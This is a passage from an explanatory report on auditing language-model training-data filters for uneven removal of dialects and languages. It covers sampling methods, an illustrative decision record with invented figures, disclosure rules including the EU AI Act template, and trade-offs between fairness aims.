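Auditors who use self-descriptions don't have to guess people's traits from their writing style. But people who write an "about" page may differ from people who post only in forums, and many of these pages don't mention the trait an auditor wants to study. *AboutMe* leaves out race and gender because fewer pages state them explicitly and the risk of error was higher. It also advises reporting only combined results and paraphrasing any quoted text, so that readers can't trace the text to a person.

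Location is easier to extract. In a check of 200 "about" pages, *AboutMe* found that its program identified the country correctly on 91%. However, only 79% of sites were based in or came from the country they mentioned most. Even the correct country does not identify the writer's dialect, since a website in Nigeria may use Nigerian Pidgin, Nigerian English or British-style formal English.

**Donated text** gives the most reliable labels, but it is usually scarce and may not resemble web pages. Even carefully collected text can produce a false gap in removal rates between groups. *DiaLLM* (2026) cleaned collections of English compiled by country for linguistic research, keeping all of the British and Nigerian text but only 38% of the Canadian text and 37% of the Hong Kong text. The researchers attribute this to differences in formatting, transcription and completeness. Auditors should therefore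 convert all donated text to the same plain format before running the filters.

These methods work best together because a detector or location data can supply enough pages to measure small gaps, while a few hundred donated texts can show whether those gaps also appear when the labels are right. The auditor should ask donors whether the builder may also train on their writing, because some people prefer to be left out of training data.

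### Text about a group

Some audits, such as the study of Wikidata names, examine text that mentions a group rather than text its members wrote. This is a reasonable way to study how much a model can learn about the group, but it provides little evidence of how filters treat its members' own language.

Audits also need the right denominator. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters on English web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. Because these percentages leave out sentences that no filter flagged, they are not removal rates.

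Such figures can show a gap where none exists. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and a word list flags 10 in each set. The other filters flag 10 more sentences about the first group and 30 more about the second. The word list then accounts for 50% of the flagged sentences about the first group and 25% of those about the second, although it removes 1% of all sentences about each. To measure how much of a group's text a filter removes, the auditor has to divide the number of sentences it flags by the total number about that group.

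The researchers also asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged. This suggests the filters remove a lot of acceptable text, but the figure shouldn't be applied to a whole corpus. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and two students can't represent the range of opinion about what is harmful.

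### Reading removed pages in other languages

Audits that compare groups of speakers are much rarer outside English, although some teams inspect their filters' decisions. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes how the developers of a Dutch-first corpus read documents that only just pass the default thresholds, then adjust the thresholds before processing the full collection. They do this partly because the Dutch language filter may score dialects lower and so discard more of them.

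*Fine PT-PT Web* describes a more automatic check for European Portuguese. The researchers sampled 10,000 of the documents removed by each filter and 10,000 from the finished corpus, then measured how well several language models predicted them. The documents removed by Gopher's quality rules and FineWeb's rules were harder to predict, which the researchers take as confirmation that these rules remove poor text.

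This is weak evidence that the filters treat dialects fairly, because language models also predict unfamiliar dialects poorly. The researchers also chose the documents that scored worst on each filter's measure, which are the most likely to be junk. Mistakes are more likely among documents that only just failed.

Reading only the finished corpus has a similar weakness, because it can't reveal good pages that are missing. Dahir reports that a native speaker read 20 randomly chosen documents from the Somali corpus and found all of them well formed. This is a useful check for junk. However, Dahir acknowledges that the quality filter, which compares pages with Wikipedia, gives lower scores to news with many Somali names. Reading the removed pages would show how much news the corpus lost.

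Removal rates need careful comparison between languages because the pages themselves can differ. *propella-1* (2026) compared six languages in FineWeb2 and found large differences in how commercial and how informative their pages were, even after the same pipeline. The researchers think this mostly reflects what is online in each language. A higher removal rate for Finnish than for German could therefore mean that the filter handles Finnish badly or that more of the Finnish pages are adverts.

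Speakers of each language can tell these explanations apart by reading 50 pages drawn at random from everything the filter removed in that language, as well as pages from just below the threshold. The random sample gives a rough estimate of how much good writing the filter removes in each language.

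## Deciding and documenting the defaults

An audit measures how much of each group's writing a filter removes, but someone still has to decide whether that loss is acceptable. When a filter is left at its default, often nobody has made that decision. A builder can make it by testing at least one alternative, comparing the results for each group, and recording the choice and the reason for it.

### A record for each step

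The record should have one entry for each step of the pipeline, with seven fields:

1. the setting, copied from the code
2. where it came from
3. the alternatives the builder tried
4. the removal rate for each group or, for a tokenizer, the number of tokens each group needs
5. the reason for the choice
6. who made it
7. when someone will review it

Some steps need several entries because they combine many rules. Purely technical settings, such as the method for finding exact copies, need no entry. The builder should write each entry before processing the full crawl, while the setting is still easy to change.

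Suppose a US developer is building an English model for the general public and has inherited FineWeb's language identification threshold of 0.65. Speakers of three varieties of English have collected 1,000 good web pages in each variety, and the developer runs the identifier on these pages at four thresholds. All the figures except the thresholds are invented.

| Threshold | Standard US English removed | Indian English removed | AAL removed | Share of kept pages not in English |
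|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.65 | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 1.8% | 4.4% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 22% | 31% | 0.2% |

The developer then fills in the entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | Keep a page if lid.176 gives English a score of at least 0.65 |
| Origin | Copied from FineWeb |
| Alternatives tried | 0.5, 0.8 and 0.99 |
| Removal by group | Standard US English 0.9%, Indian English 2.0%, AAL 3.0% |
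| Reason | A threshold of 0.5 would save nine more AAL pages per 1,000 but more than double the share of non-English pages. Higher thresholds remove many more good pages and little extra non-English text. |
| Decided by | The head of data, after consulting ten speakers of AAL and Indian English. Two of them preferred 0.5. |
| Review | In 12 months, or sooner if the identifier changes or any group's removal rate passes 5% |

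The reason includes both what the threshold loses and what it keeps out, so a reader can disagree with it. Someone who thinks a large model can tolerate 1.9% stray text could use the same figures to argue for a threshold of 0.5. "FineWeb uses 0.65" would give only the source of the number.

A developer without time for tests can still write "none tried" under "alternatives", so an auditor knows where to look first. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that builders state why they used a source, even if they chose it because it was available or gave good results.

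### What developers publish now

Two standard forms of documentation date from 2018. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. Its questions cover why a dataset exists, what it contains, and how its makers collected and cleaned it. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement, which describes the language varieties in a dataset and the people who wrote and labelled the text. A decision record would fit into either form, but neither has a field for the share of each group's text that the makers removed.

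In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues give companies points for disclosing their data processing methods, the purpose of each method and how they carry it out. They give another point for disclosing the mix of languages in the training data. None of the 100 indicators covers removal rates by group or token counts by language.

Few companies disclose even the mix of languages in their data. IBM does, and judging by the published scores, Writer is the only other company that might. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned a single point for disclosing properties of their data, in each case its size, and the other eight companies earned none.

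The Index covers only companies, so it leaves out open models from non-profits and universities. The *Olmo 3* paper gives the number of documents left after each stage, but only as totals for all English pages. FineWeb2's developers come closer to a decision record, since they tested alternative thresholds and published the share of pages removed for some languages.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines 16 notable open releases and finds that none includes the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI calls for. Mozilla contrasts them with Apertus, a model whose developer, a Swiss public consortium, released its weights, data and training code. When a developer also releases its filters, outsiders who have suitable text from each group can calculate how much of it the filters remove.

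### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this requirement also covers open-source models. Since August 2026, providers that don't publish a summary have risked fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

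The template does not require removal rates by group. Its main requirements on languages and processing are narrower:

- **Languages.** Providers describe the languages in the training data "where applicable", with a focus on the EU's official languages. This focus leaves out Catalan and Basque, for example.
- **Regional and demographic characteristics.** For the training data as a whole, providers describe these only if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give.
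- **Filtering.** Providers give a general description of how they remove illegal content. The template expressly excludes "data selection practices", such as filtering to make a model more capable.
- **Tokenizers.** Providers may mention the tokenization method they used to calculate the size of the data, but they don't have to.

The description covers the data after processing, so a provider could truthfully list French without mentioning that its quality filter had removed most pages from Québec or Senegal.

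The European Commission says it limited the requirements to protect trade secrets, including exactly how providers curate their data. This concern is reasonable for a filter's design, but much less so for its removal rates, which reveal little about how the filter works. The Commission also expects the summaries to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and protect linguistic diversity, but the companies can do this only roughly without information about filtering.

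Open Future's *AIA transparency template blueprint v.2.0* (2024) proposed a more demanding template than the EU's, under which providers would describe their filtering and tokenization, including the metrics that determine the cut-off for what enters a dataset, and estimate linguistic and regional proportions where feasible. Providers can still publish a decision record in the EU template's optional box for other information about data processing.

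### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can count tokens themselves if a company publishes its tokenizer or offers a counting service. Roy and colleagues recommend that developers publish token counts by language in model cards, the short documents that describe a model.

Câmara lists eight tests that a buyer can run through an ordinary interface, three of which can reveal something about the pipeline. In one, the buyer measures the token premium. In another, the buyer asks which base model a product uses and compares the answer with public configuration files, which may show that the product inherited its tokenizer.

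In the third test, an auditor gives the model the opening of a well-known text and measures how much of the rest it reproduces word for word. The auditor could try this with poems or songs in a dialect. A long exact continuation would be strong evidence that the training data contained the text. The auditor would learn very little from a failure, because the developer may have filtered the text out, the crawler may have missed it, or the model may have seen it too rarely to memorise it.

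Nobody can work out a secret filter's removal rates from the finished model. Suppose 0.1% of a model's training pages are in a dialect. Perhaps 0.1% of the crawled pages were in the dialect, and the filter treated them like any others. Or perhaps 0.5% were, and the filter was only a fifth as likely to keep them as the average page. The two pipelines could produce equally good or bad models. Câmara adds that companies often place further filters around a model, so a poor answer in a dialect may not come from the training data.

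A company could let outsiders check its filter without revealing how it works. An auditor would submit test pages from each group, and the company would report only whether each page passed. The company would need to limit the number of pages, because spammers could use unlimited results to learn how to get past the filter.

### Aims that can conflict

People who agree on the removal rates may still disagree about whether they are fair, because they have different aims.

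| Aim | Argument for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal removal rates | It is cheap to check and identifies the filter at fault | It does nothing about groups with little text online |
| Shares that match the population | It makes up for a shortage of text online | Someone has to choose the population, and small groups' text soon runs out |
| Equal model performance | It is closest to what users experience | Testing is expensive, and a developer could meet the aim by making the model worse for the majority |
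| A model openly built for some users | It is honest and within reach of a small developer | Other people may have no good alternative |

The first two aims can conflict. Suppose a crawl has 990,000 good pages in a country's standard variety and 10,000 in a dialect that 10% of the population speaks.

| Aim | Standard pages kept | Dialect pages kept | Dialect's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal removal rates of 50% | 495,000 | 5,000 | 1% |
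| Shares that match the population | 90,000 | 10,000 | 10% |

To match the population, the developer has to keep every dialect page and remove 91% of the standard ones. The corpus is then a fifth as large as it would be with equal removal rates, which would probably make the model worse for everyone.

Repeating text can partly solve this problem. If the developer removes half of each group's pages and then uses every remaining dialect page 11 times, the dialect makes up 10% of the training text. Models handled that much repetition when researchers mixed a scarce language with English, but nobody has shown that they can do so with dialects. Repeating the 5,000 pages also doesn't add to the variety of writing in them.

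A dialect's share of speakers in the population is also a doubtful standard for web text. Deas and colleagues describe AAL as underrepresented in all 12 corpora compared with US demographics. But people who speak AAL at home may write their business websites in standard English, in which case AAL's share of the text would be smaller than its share of speakers even with a neutral pipeline.

Equal removal rates across groups are the most practical aim for a single filter, as long as the test uses pages that each group's speakers consider good. Otherwise the filter would seem unfair to a group with more spam among its pages. For the finished model, performance matters more than equal removal rates.

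Gururangan and colleagues want developers to state what a corpus is for, and suggest abandoning the idea of a general-purpose corpus. This suits a company that makes a French legal assistant, but it is a weak excuse for a model that schools or public offices expect everyone to use.

### Reasons not to include more

Including more of a group's writing doesn't always benefit the group, because the writers may not want a company to train on their text. Gururangan and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they collected school newspaper articles without asking the students, many of whom were minors. They used the articles only to test the filter and did not release them.

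This objection applies to everyone's web pages, so it can't justify a filter that removes one dialect more often than another. It is stronger when a developer specifically seeks out text from a small community, whose members may be easy to identify. Measuring representation can also threaten privacy. Gururangan and colleagues warn that tracking authors' demographics on a large scale would involve invasive surveillance. Auditing donated texts instead reduces this risk.

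Adding more African American Language (AAL) to a training set can also add more caricatures of it. Deas and colleagues report that more than a quarter of the AAL texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a language model to generate. But the three AAL speakers who judged the texts often disagreed about what was appropriate. Their agreement score was 0.19, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These results are a reason to look for better sources of AAL, such as ordinary conversations that speakers have agreed to share, and to avoid letting one person decide what counts as authentic.

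Some AAL speakers also prefer a chatbot that replies in mainstream English. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) took 100 conversations in which a chatbot played a role such as doctor or teacher, and had three language models rewrite its replies in light, medium and strong AAL. Twelve university students who regularly used AAL rated the versions. The mainstream English version scored highest on every measure of how well the chatbot came across, including warmth, trustworthiness and similarity to the student.

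The result was different for speech. The eight students who rated spoken versions preferred an African American voice to a standard American one. The most successful combination was an African American voice speaking mainstream English.

The students may have been rejecting poor imitations rather than AAL itself. The replies in strong AAL, which scored worst, relied heavily on respelling words to suggest pronunciation. Raters also commented that most models sounded like a young man, although the researchers had told the models to write as a middle-aged woman. Finch and colleagues acknowledge that their raters came from one university and judged other people's conversations instead of having their own. The models, including GPT-4o, are also old now.

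The study is a good reason not to make a chatbot imitate a user's dialect by default. It is not evidence for removing AAL from training data, because the researchers rewrote only the chatbot's side of each conversation and so did not test whether it understood users who write in AAL. A model can learn to understand a dialect and still reply in mainstream English unless the user asks for something else.

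### Who decides

Engineers choose most of these settings, and speakers of the languages usually check the results later. Volunteers labelled the web pages in CommonLID, and native speakers checked samples of FineWeb2. Their work exposed serious errors, but the researchers had already decided what to ask them.

Public consultation reaches more people but can have little to do with any particular setting. The EU template drew on more than 430 responses from groups that included AI companies, copyright holders, academics and civil society organisations. It is much more specific about copyright than about language.

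Communities have the most control when they own the data. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. This approach works for material a community has collected itself, but it gives speakers no control over pages already in Common Crawl.

For web text, a developer can involve speakers before fixing a threshold. It could pay them to choose the test pages, show them what each threshold removes, and record their objections with the decision. The group should be larger than three, given how much the AAL speakers disagreed about C4. The developer should also recruit extra people at the start, because Finch and colleagues lost participants during the study even though they paid $10 to $15 an hour.

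A named person at the company should make the final choice, because only the company can change its pipeline. If a community supplied the text, its members should also be able to refuse or withdraw permission before training starts, since removing a text's influence from a finished model is much harder than leaving the text out.
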